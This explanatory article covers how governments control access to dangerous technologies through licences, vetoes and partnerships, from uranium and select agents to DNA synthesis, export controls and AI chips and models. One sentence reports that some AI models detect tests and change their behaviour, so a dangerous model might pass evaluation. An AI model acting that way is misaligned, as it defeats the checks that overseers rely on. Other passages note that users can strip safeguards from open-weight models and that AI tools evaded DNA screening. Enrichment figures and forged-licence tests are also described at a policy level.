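# Government control of access to dangerous technologies: licences, vetoes and partnerships

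## What is controlled, and three ways to control it

Government control of access to dangerous technologies means deciding, by law or by agreement, who may hold, use, sell or publish things that can do harm on a large scale. It covers nuclear materials, disease-causing organisms, strong encryption, detailed satellite images, advanced computer chips and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Almost all of these are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and harmful uses, so an outright ban would block the civilian uses too. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the first attempts to govern atomic energy, found that scientists and officials of the 1940s had already reached this conclusion and looked for ways to limit the danger while keeping the benefit. States have relied mainly on three methods: requiring permission in advance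 (a licence), keeping the power to say no (a veto), and gaining influence by agreement with those who hold the technology (a partnership).

### What a government can take hold of

A government can control a material, such as uranium or a frozen virus sample, or the equipment that makes or processes it. It can also try to control knowledge, such as a weapon design or a scientific paper. It can try to control the people who have that knowledge by deciding who may work in a laboratory or enter the country. When a supplier keeps the sensitive technology and sells only the use of it, as a satellite operator sells pictures, the government can control access to that service.

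Physical goods, information and people differ greatly in how hard they are to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a distinction from economics to explain why. The holder of a physical good can keep others from using it, and one person's use leaves less for the next. Neither is true of published information. Copies of an article keep circulating after the website that hosted it takes it down, and each new copy costs almost nothing. The paper's example of a failed control is the US government's attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Privacy and freedom of thought and association rightly limit how far a government may control people.

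Control is easier where there is a chokepoint, a scarce input that everyone who wants the technology must obtain. The government can then watch a few sites and suppliers and mostly leave the users alone. According to Sastry and colleagues, a good chokepoint has four properties: outsiders can detect it, its owner can exclude others from it, officials can measure it, and few suppliers make it. Enriched uranium does well on all four, and later proposals rely on it as an example.

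### How uranium becomes fuel or a bomb

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a different mass) that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them using their tiny difference in mass. It spins uranium gas through hundreds or thousands of linked centrifuges, each of which enriches the gas slightly. Most power reactors use about 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 93%. An explosive becomes theoretically possible at around 20%, but it would be very heavy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says it would need more than 200 kilograms of 20% material, compared with about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium for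 a first-generation bomb.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 93% is already done when it reaches the 5% used in power stations, as Holdren's arithmetic shows. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making one kilogram of 93% uranium from natural uranium takes about 202 units. A plant that starts from reactor fuel needs 19.7 kilograms of 5% material, which took about 144 units to produce, or 71% of the total, leaving 58. The same centrifuges can make either product. About 2,900 modern centrifuges can keep one large reactor in fuel, and by Holdren's figures they could instead enrich enough uranium each year for roughly 15 bombs of the simplest design, or about twice as many of a more efficient one.

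Reprocessing is the other route. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel. A reprocessing plant separates out the plutonium, which can then be used in a reactor or a weapon. US law classes both plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotope 233 or 235 as "special nuclear material".

A state cannot build a nuclear bomb if it can neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel for plutonium, and cannot get either material from someone else. Sastry and colleagues cite historical research finding that access to design information has often not been enough. Inspectors therefore concentrate on the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, a system of checks on whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these checks as a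 combination of accounts of declared material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. But detection is only part of control. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Iran's case shows that inspectors can identify a breach and the consequences can still take decades to follow.

### Weights, training compute and remote access

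A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. The main expense is training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says that the first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Regulators can set thresholds for "training compute", the amount of calculation used in training; Sastry and colleagues mention a threshold of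 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Running a single copy of the trained model takes far less computation.

Developers let others use their models in two main ways. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API). This lets the developer refuse a customer or filter a request. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and can no longer cut off access to them.

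Chips are the obvious candidate for AI's chokepoint. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), and Sastry and colleagues note that TSMC depends in turn on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Supply is more concentrated than in the nuclear trade, where each of the dual-use goods that exporting states jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. The comparison works best if chips correspond to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants. Trained models then correspond to enriched uranium, but that part of the comparison fails, as explained below.

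### Licence, veto and partnership

Suppose a company asks the responsible ministry for permission to open an enrichment plant, and the ministry never responds. If the law requires a licence, the plant stays shut, because running it without permission is unlawful. If the ministry has only a veto, the plant opens, because the ministry has not objected. If the ministry is a partner, whether the plant opens depends on its agreement with the company. The ministry may own a third of the shares, supply the uranium or have engineers on the site, but by not responding it fails to use whatever influence this gives it.

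Five questions distinguish the three models: what happens if the government does nothing, who must prove what, when the government learns of the activity, what it can do about it, and who can challenge the decision. The first is the most telling. The answers below are for the pure form of each model.

| | Licence | Veto | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the government does nothing | The activity remains unlawful | The activity goes ahead | The activity goes ahead on the agreed terms |
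| Who must prove what | The applicant must show that it meets the standard | The government must find grounds to object | Nobody, beyond what the agreement demands |
| When the government learns of it | Before it begins | On notice, if the law requires notice; otherwise whenever it finds out | As early as the agreement allows, often from the inside |
| What the government can do | Refuse, set conditions, suspend or revoke | Block or undo, or name conditions for not blocking | Use its votes, supplies or test results, or withdraw |
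| Who can challenge the decision | The applicant, and sometimes members of the public | The party it blocks, often on narrow grounds where security is at stake | The partners, under the agreement; outsiders seldom |

A licence usually brings continuing duties. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which considers licences for AI, observes that companies in high-risk industries tend to need permission first, then report regularly to the government and follow safety rules. A government could require a licence to release an AI model widely, which is closer to normal practice in other industries, or to develop one at all. The argument for licensing development is that someone may steal or leak a model before its developer applies to release it.

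Partnerships vary more than licences or vetoes, ranging from a testing agreement to full joint ownership. The most ambitious version of joint ownership was the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

In practice, few controls are purely a licence, a veto or a partnership. Under the agreement by which Russia provided Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, Russia also supplies the fuel and takes it away after use. That is a partnership, but a supplier who can stop deliveries also holds something very like a veto, and Holdren lists fear of a cutoff as one plausible reason for Iran's own enrichment programme. Elsewhere, an operator may need both a licence from its own regulator and the approval of the state that sold it the fuel (a consent right) before reprocessing fuel. Labels can also mislead. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review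 Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the American review of AI models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and carries no authority to block a launch. Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls it a de facto licensing system.

### The two errors

Any control on access can let through something harmful or block something harmless. Better information reduces both errors. Without it, a stricter control lets through fewer harmful things but blocks more harmless ones.

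Even a fairly good review can refuse many more harmless applications than dangerous ones. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 applications, of which 10 are dangerous, and its review catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones. It will refuse nine dangerous applications and about 50 harmless ones, so more than four-fifths of its refusals will be mistakes, and it will still approve one dangerous application. Whether the review is worth having depends on how much harm is prevented by refusing the nine dangerous applications. Sastry and colleagues would reserve controls on computing power for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, and leave the rest to fines, taxes and penalties after the fact.

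An overworked or indifferent office will block harmless things if it issues licences and let harmful things pass if it holds a veto. Officials probably hear more about the harmful things they let pass than the harmless things they block, because a disaster has a date and victims, while research that nobody did leaves little trace.

Controls also go out of date. A list of controlled items becomes too loose when a new danger is missing from it, and too strict when a listed item is already on open sale, which is why Sastry and colleagues want AI thresholds reviewed at least once a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports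 that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A dangerous model might therefore pass an honest and competent test, a problem that does not arise with uranium.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Many people think the nuclear comparison does more harm than good. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it conceptually flawed and likely to make people too hopeful about controlling the spread of models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison. It accepts that nuclear technology and AI differ greatly but still finds the comparison useful, partly because it helps to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

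Zaidi and Dafoe list ownership first among the differences. States controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies build most AI. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025. A government that wants to know what exists must therefore ask companies for the information, buy it or compel them to disclose it. Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI in 2021 as more public than nuclear work had been. That has partly reversed, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basics such as dataset size and training duration for several of their largest systems.

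AI is also already used across the economy, whereas nuclear technology in the 1940s was used in a few places and had unclear commercial value. Blocking something harmless by mistake would therefore do much more economic damage with AI. This is a stronger objection to controls on models than to controls on chips, because the chips in question are a tiny share of the market. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

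The nuclear analogy is weakest on copying. Model weights are a file that can be copied easily, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium is in one place and a second kilogram takes as much work to make as the first. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, concede that the release of weights has no obvious nuclear parallel, since it lets a person with moderate skill skip the training that chip controls were meant to make difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the resulting spread as irreversible and says that users can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, according to CFG's *Beyond the binary*. If that continues, a control on the leading developers will delay the spread of any given capability by only months, unless it also covers developers who publish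 their weights.

Verification is weaker too, though how much weaker is in dispute. Outsiders can observe a nuclear test or a missile deployment, but chips emit no radiation for a port detector to pick up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) nevertheless argues that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that those chips are being used for something else, no large secret project can be under way. Mauricio Baker, whose study of arms control Hatz discusses, also thinks that early preparation could reduce the problem to a scale that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Both arguments concern hardware. Judging what a finished model can do is harder, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, because the inspector has to be about as capable as the model, whereas a nuclear inspector can weigh uranium without being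 able to build a bomb.

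## Licences to hold nuclear material and dangerous pathogens

### From state ownership to licences

The United States first controlled nuclear material through government ownership rather than licences. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material under government control, administered by a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The government also owned the production plants and reactors. Only the United States had the bomb in 1946, so Congress worried mainly that American material would reach someone else, and the surest way to prevent that was for the government to keep all of it.

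By 1954 that reasoning had weakened. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in August 1953, which according to the encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts* made extreme secrecy obsolete and allies more important. At home, Republicans in Congress had always favoured private ownership and had started drafting amendments by 1950, but they made little headway until Eisenhower took office. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms build and run reactors under licence, but section 52 kept all special nuclear material in government ownership, so a utility with its own reactor still had to lease its fuel.

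Leasing suited an industry with a handful of plants. By late 1963 utilities were starting to order reactors as commercial investments, and each new one would have added to the fuel that the government had to own and finance. In August 1964 President Johnson signed a law that ended the ownership requirement. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called it the most significant amendment since 1954 and pointed to the progress that nuclear power had made since then. But section 20 of Congress's *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) left the AEC's power to regulate the material unchanged. In 1974 Congress broke up the AEC, which had been both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation in 1975.

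### Getting and keeping a licence

Anyone who wants to hold special nuclear material applies to the NRC or, for amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction, usually to a state government that licenses them by agreement with the NRC. Applicants must state the place, the purpose, and the type, form and amount of material. They must also show that their staff are qualified and explain how they will keep workers safe, account for the material and guard it. The NRC advises firms that want medium-sized quantities to approach it early with details of the plant's layout and the material's route through it. These firms also need an information security programme at that stage, because the plans are sensitive.

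Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) send the applicant written questions, check the applicant's calculations, and assess safety and environmental effects. People whose interests are at stake can ask for a hearing. The NRC must refuse a licence that would endanger national security or pose an unreasonable risk to public health.

The licence limits what material the holder may have, where they may keep it and what they may use it for. Federal regulations (eCFR) require anyone holding a gram or more to keep records and file reports. A holder who discovers a theft or loss must report it within an hour. Inspectors visit, and some work permanently at the two fuel plants that hold the most sensitive material. The NRC grades breaches by severity. It can fine a company more than $350,000 a day for each violation, and it can suspend or revoke the licence. Wilfully holding the material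 without a licence is punishable by up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender meant to harm the United States.

How strict the security rules are depends on how useful the material would be to a bomb-maker. NRC's *Material Control and Accounting Amendments* (2002) set out three categories:

| Material | Category I (strictest) | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | 500 g or less |
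| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | 1 kg or less |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Less than 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched above natural but below 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

A site could stay under each limit separately and still hold a worrying amount in total, so the NRC adds the materials together. It calls the result a "formula quantity" when it reaches 5,000 grams, as NRC's *Formula quantity* explains:

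grams = (grams of U-235) + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

A laboratory must meet Category I rules, including armed guards and federal clearance for staff with access to the material, if it holds at least 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, or at least 2 kg of uranium-233 or plutonium. When a laboratory holds a mixture, each gram of uranium-233 or plutonium counts as 2.5 grams of uranium-235, which is the ratio between the two limits. For example, 3,000 grams of such uranium-235 and 1,000 grams of plutonium would each be in Category II alone, but together they count as 3,000 + 2.5 × 1,000 = 5,500 grams, which puts the laboratory in Category I. The uranium-235 threshold is about a fifth of what a first-generation bomb would need, which leaves some margin for error.

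### Undercover tests of the licensing system

Licensing fails if sellers accept forged licences. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested several times whether they do. Its tests involved radioactive sources, such as the caesium-137 and iridium-192 in medical and industrial equipment, rather than the special nuclear material described above. These sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but a terrorist could scatter them with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". They have their own categories, from 1 (the most dangerous) to 5. A category 3 quantity is enough to cause permanent injury, and category 2 starts at ten times the category 3 minimum.

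GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the latest test and sums up the earlier ones. GAO's *Nuclear Security* gives more detail on 2016.

| Test | What the investigators did | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Took radioactive material through US ports of entry with a fraudulent licence | They got through | Customs revised its procedures, but GAO found in 2008 and 2018 that officials were not applying them properly |
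| 2007 | Set up a shell company, got a genuine licence and altered it | Sellers agreed to supply a dangerous quantity | The NRC adopted three recommendations, one of them ineffectively |
| 2016 | Applied for licences through three fictitious companies | Controls worked twice; the third company got a licence, altered it and lined up a category 2 quantity | By 2022 the NRC had adopted none of the recommendations |
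| 2022 | Used five shell companies and forged licences to order category 3 sources | Two sellers shipped; a third order failed | The NRC sent out reminders and worked on a new rule |

For the 2022 test, the investigators did not apply for a licence but made counterfeits from pictures of licences on the internet, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. They refused each shipment on arrival, so the material stayed with the carrier. By buying from more than one seller, they could have built up a category 2 quantity without going through the category 2 checks. The NRC's formula for special nuclear material adds up everything on a site, but nobody was adding up these purchases. A foreign seller stopped the remaining order by checking the licence with the state regulator, which called the FBI. No rule required the seller to check, and the seller lost a sale by doing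 so.

Three orders are too few to estimate a failure rate. GAO also targeted a weakness it already knew about, and it did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities, because sellers must verify those licences. The tests are therefore good evidence of a gap in one tier, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the system.

Inaction by a regulator can delay fixes to the licensing system as well as decisions on applications. The gap in checks on category 3 licences remains. In March 2024 the commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision on the rule that would have made sellers verify these licences, and GAO recorded no further action as of March 2026. The NRC has also postponed work on making licences harder to forge, and expects to finish it in early 2027. *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026), a rule the NRC proposed in April 2026, covers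 only categories 1 and 2. The commissioners had also deadlocked in 2009, when they split two to two on whether to track category 3 sources nationally, so those sources stayed untracked.

The NRC and GAO disagree about which harms to count. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that its main concern is prompt deaths and direct radiation injuries, which a category 3 source would be unlikely to cause. GAO also counts deaths during an evacuation, which it thinks could number in the hundreds, and economic damage, which it thinks could reach billions of dollars. A 2019 accident at the University of Washington supports GAO's view, since about one curie of caesium-137, less than a category 3 quantity, led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs. On that evidence, the NRC's test leaves out most of the damage a dirty bomb would do, and checking a licence by phone would probably cost little by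 comparison.

### How long a reactor review takes, and what it costs

People who want to build reactors complain of the opposite error, a regulator that blocks or delays safe projects. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that were later completed. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the text of President Trump's Executive Order 14300, gives these figures and attributes the decline to the NRC. Slower growth in electricity demand after the 1970s and nuclear construction that ran far over budget also contributed.

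NuScale, an American company, applied for certification of its small modular reactor design on 31 December 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its technical review in August 2020, within the planned 42 months. Fortune (2023) reported that the rule certifying the design followed in January 2023, six years after the application. NuScale still had no permission to build the reactor, because a certified design also needs a licence for a particular site.

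NuScale said it had spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing its application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. The application was 12,000 pages long, with 2 million more pages of supporting material. NEI (2018), the industry's trade association, reported that NuScale expected to pay the regulator, the NRC, only $55–65 million for the review, after paying $12 million during eight years of talks before applying. This is close to the average for design certifications, which by the NRC's figures have taken 179,395 staff hours, or about $57 million at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour.

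So the fees came to about a seventh of what NuScale said it spent. A good part of the rest must have paid for engineering and tests that a careful designer would do anyway, so the cost of regulation is somewhere between the fees and $500 million. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of it.

In *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the NRC blames both NuScale and itself for slowing the review. NuScale applied before it had finished designing the pipework or testing a new valve in the emergency cooling system, and then changed the design during the review. It asked for 60 days to answer each question instead of the 30 that the NRC had proposed, and met that deadline only about 70% of the time. The NRC gave NuScale no cost estimate and exceeded its own internal estimates. It also divided the work among specialists who did not always know how much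 their part mattered to safety. The account is fairly candid, although an agency reviewing itself has reasons to be lenient.

The review also did some good by identifying problems that led to design changes. One was that the chain reaction might restart after the emergency cooling system had operated. Licensing is meant to catch this sort of fault, and a faster review would need to catch it too.

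Experience with a design helps speed up later reviews. NuScale applied for approval of a larger version of its reactor in December 2022, and the NRC approved it in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. Building one still required further permits or licences, which Utility Dive reported could take another 30 months or longer.

### The reforms of 2024 and 2025

Congress acted first, with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy. The Act also lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors. Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, went much further. It set a maximum of 18 months for a decision on building and operating a new reactor, enforced by caps on the NRC's fees, and directed the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation does some harm. It also cut back the role of the Advisory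 Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, and required the NRC to rewrite its regulations by 23 November 2026.

The NRC has completed part of this work. Part 53, a new licensing framework for reactors of any technology, became final in March 2026, though work on it began before the order. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) set fixed fee caps that took effect on 17 August. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactors built for the Energy and War Departments. This was the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the one the government tested. In November the NRC announced a rule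 that narrows the expert committee's reviews to new or safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

The biggest rule changes were running late. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal, released only in July, that may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation. That month, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) listed more than a dozen rules due to be finished after the November deadline. They included the main reactor licensing rule and the new radiation limits, both due at the end of December 2026, and several others due in March 2027. It is too early to tell whether 18-month reviews will be as good as the 42-month reviews were. An applicant who submits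 an unfinished design, as NuScale did, will probably have trouble under either schedule.

### The Select Agent Program

The United States also requires permission to hold the most dangerous pathogens. In 1995, in a fraud much like GAO's, Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with white-supremacist ties, used the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory to order plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Having the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with wire fraud. Congress responded with controls on transfers in 1996 and extended them to possession and use in 2002, after the anthrax letters.

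Under the resulting Federal Select Agent Program, the health and agriculture departments keep a list of more than 60 organisms and toxins. A laboratory must register before it holds any of them, say what work it will do and where, and accept inspections. The FBI checks each person who will have access against criminal, immigration and other records. The law bars several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years. Holding a listed organism without registration is punishable by up to five years in prison.

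This is effectively a licence, but it cannot work in quite the same way as the nuclear one. An inspector can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains. Bacteria grow, so someone can take a trace from a flask without noticeably reducing its contents, then grow as much as they like elsewhere. The programme therefore has no quantity threshold for living organisms equivalent to the 5,000 grams used for nuclear material. Counting vials does little to reveal theft, so security depends much more on the people who have access.

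The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before any trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not prove it alone. If the FBI is right, registration would not have stopped the attack, because the laboratory would have registered and Ivins's job gave him access to it. Controls on radioactive sources have the same weakness. In 2019 police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three iridium devices from his employer and, according to a court filing, meant to release the material at a shopping mall.

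Psychiatrists who reviewed Ivins's medical records after his death thought his history should have disqualified him. But in 2009 the government's biosecurity advisory board had advised against a national personnel reliability programme, partly for lack of evidence that such programmes can predict who will become dangerous. Because so few biologists are would-be attackers, most of the people flagged would be harmless. Since 2012, as a compromise, the government has required laboratories that work with the most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, to assess staff before giving them access and to keep watching for warning signs afterwards.

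The controls have probably made research more expensive. Dias and colleagues (2010) compared publications before and after the new laws and found that research on anthrax and Ebola produced between a half and a fifth as many papers per dollar as before. Part of that drop may reflect the sudden increase in biodefence funding after 2001, which laboratories could not turn into papers at once. Registration also does not prevent ordinary mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax spores that it believed were dead.

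### Ordering DNA instead of the organism

A list of controlled organisms does little to stop someone from making one. Companies sell DNA made to a sequence the customer supplies. In 2002 a team at Stony Brook University in New York reported that it had made infectious poliovirus from such DNA, and in 2018 a Canadian team described building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from fragments it had bought commercially. The Select Agent rules cover some complete viral genomes that can produce an infectious virus, but they generally don't cover short fragments, and a company that sells only those need not register. Both teams were experienced virologists, so skill is still a barrier, but neither needed a sample from a registered laboratory.

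The obvious place for a control is the company that sells the DNA. The company can screen each order by comparing it with a database of dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want any match. Many large firms have done this voluntarily for years, but others do it badly or not at all. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Like GAO's buyers, the researchers spread their orders over several sellers, none of which could see the others' sales.

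AI has made screening for dangerous sequences harder. Microsoft researchers showed in *Science* in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the screening software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been toxic.

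In April 2024 the White House issued a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, starting in spring 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to make it enforceable. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new version. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 endorsed the same basic requirement and called for a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers, which would help them detect orders split among several companies.

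No federal law required American companies to screen when Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 to make it compulsory. The European Commission had proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. A law matters because a funding condition binds only universities and other recipients of federal grants, who are mostly not the buyers of concern. Private buyers can still use whichever company screens least.

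## Export licences and limits on sharing knowledge

Export licences govern which goods and information may leave the United States, while the licences for uranium and anthrax govern what people may hold inside it. Export licences have become the main American control on AI chips, and in June 2026 the government tried to apply them to AI models too.

### How an export decision works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) puts the Commerce Department in charge of exports of dual-use technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports need no licence, so an exporter first works out whether a particular export needs one.

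1. Classify the item. BIS publishes a list of sensitive items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and the reasons for controlling it. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. Most things that are not on the list can go to most places freely.
2. Check the destination. A chart sets the reasons for control against a list of countries, so the same chip may need a licence for Vietnam and none for Japan.
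3. Check the end user and the end use. Even an unlisted item may need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that it considers a risk. The same goes if the exporter knows that the buyer will use the item for missiles, say, or military intelligence.
4. Look for an exception. The regulations waive the licence for certain transactions, each with its own conditions.
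5. If no exception fits, apply. BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy Departments, which normally have 30 days to respond. An executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, though several things stop the clock. BIS then grants the licence, often with conditions, or refuses it.

BIS can tighten or relax a control considerably without changing the list of items, by changing the presumption officials start from when they review a licence application. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant has to show why it deserves an exception, while under "case-by-case review" officials start with no fixed view.

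A company that BIS refuses a licence can appeal within the Commerce Department but has little recourse beyond that, because ECRA exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to challenge agency decisions in court. Exporting without a required licence can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Deemed exports and is-informed letters

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. For example, if a chip company in California shows controlled design data to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, this counts as an export to China. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, and the regulations do not cover published information or most university research that the researchers intend to publish.

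BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a named item, user or use. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received one in August 2022 covering sales of its best chips to China, six weeks before BIS published general rules. BIS can issue these letters quickly, without publishing them or consulting anyone.

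This is formally a licence, but until the letter arrives it works more like a veto, because the company may sell freely unless BIS notices the problem and acts. Once the letter arrives, the sale is unlawful unless BIS approves it.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Nobody has settled whether an American company exports anything when its AI model, running on a computer in Virginia, answers a question from someone in Paris. Sending the model's weights to Paris would very probably be an export, because the weights are the technology itself, but the user gets only the answer.

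In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A user who sends prompts to a model does not see its weights or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

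The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version that the machine runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

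The comparison between distillation and reverse engineering is good but not decisive, since distillation may turn out to be much easier. Even then, distillation requires asking a model a large number of questions, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use by suspicious customers better than a ban on every foreigner.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, in which a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to make a controlled item. Emailing a working centrifuge design to Tehran is an export regardless of who wrote the design, and that may be true even if a model wrote it. But this approach would cover only a small number of answers, and the company cannot know which ones until the model produces them, so it is an argument for filtering answers.

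A lawsuit filed on 23 June 2026 raised some of these questions in a federal court in Washington. The regulations exempt software that anyone can obtain, so they probably do not cover a developer that publishes its model's weights, even though it gives away far more than a developer whose model only answers prompts.

### AI chips: the diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first general rules restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, it issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarised the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying it to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

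The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but relaxed the requirement for some. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. Most other countries faced a national cap equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to the end of 2027. Countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal. The rule also created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

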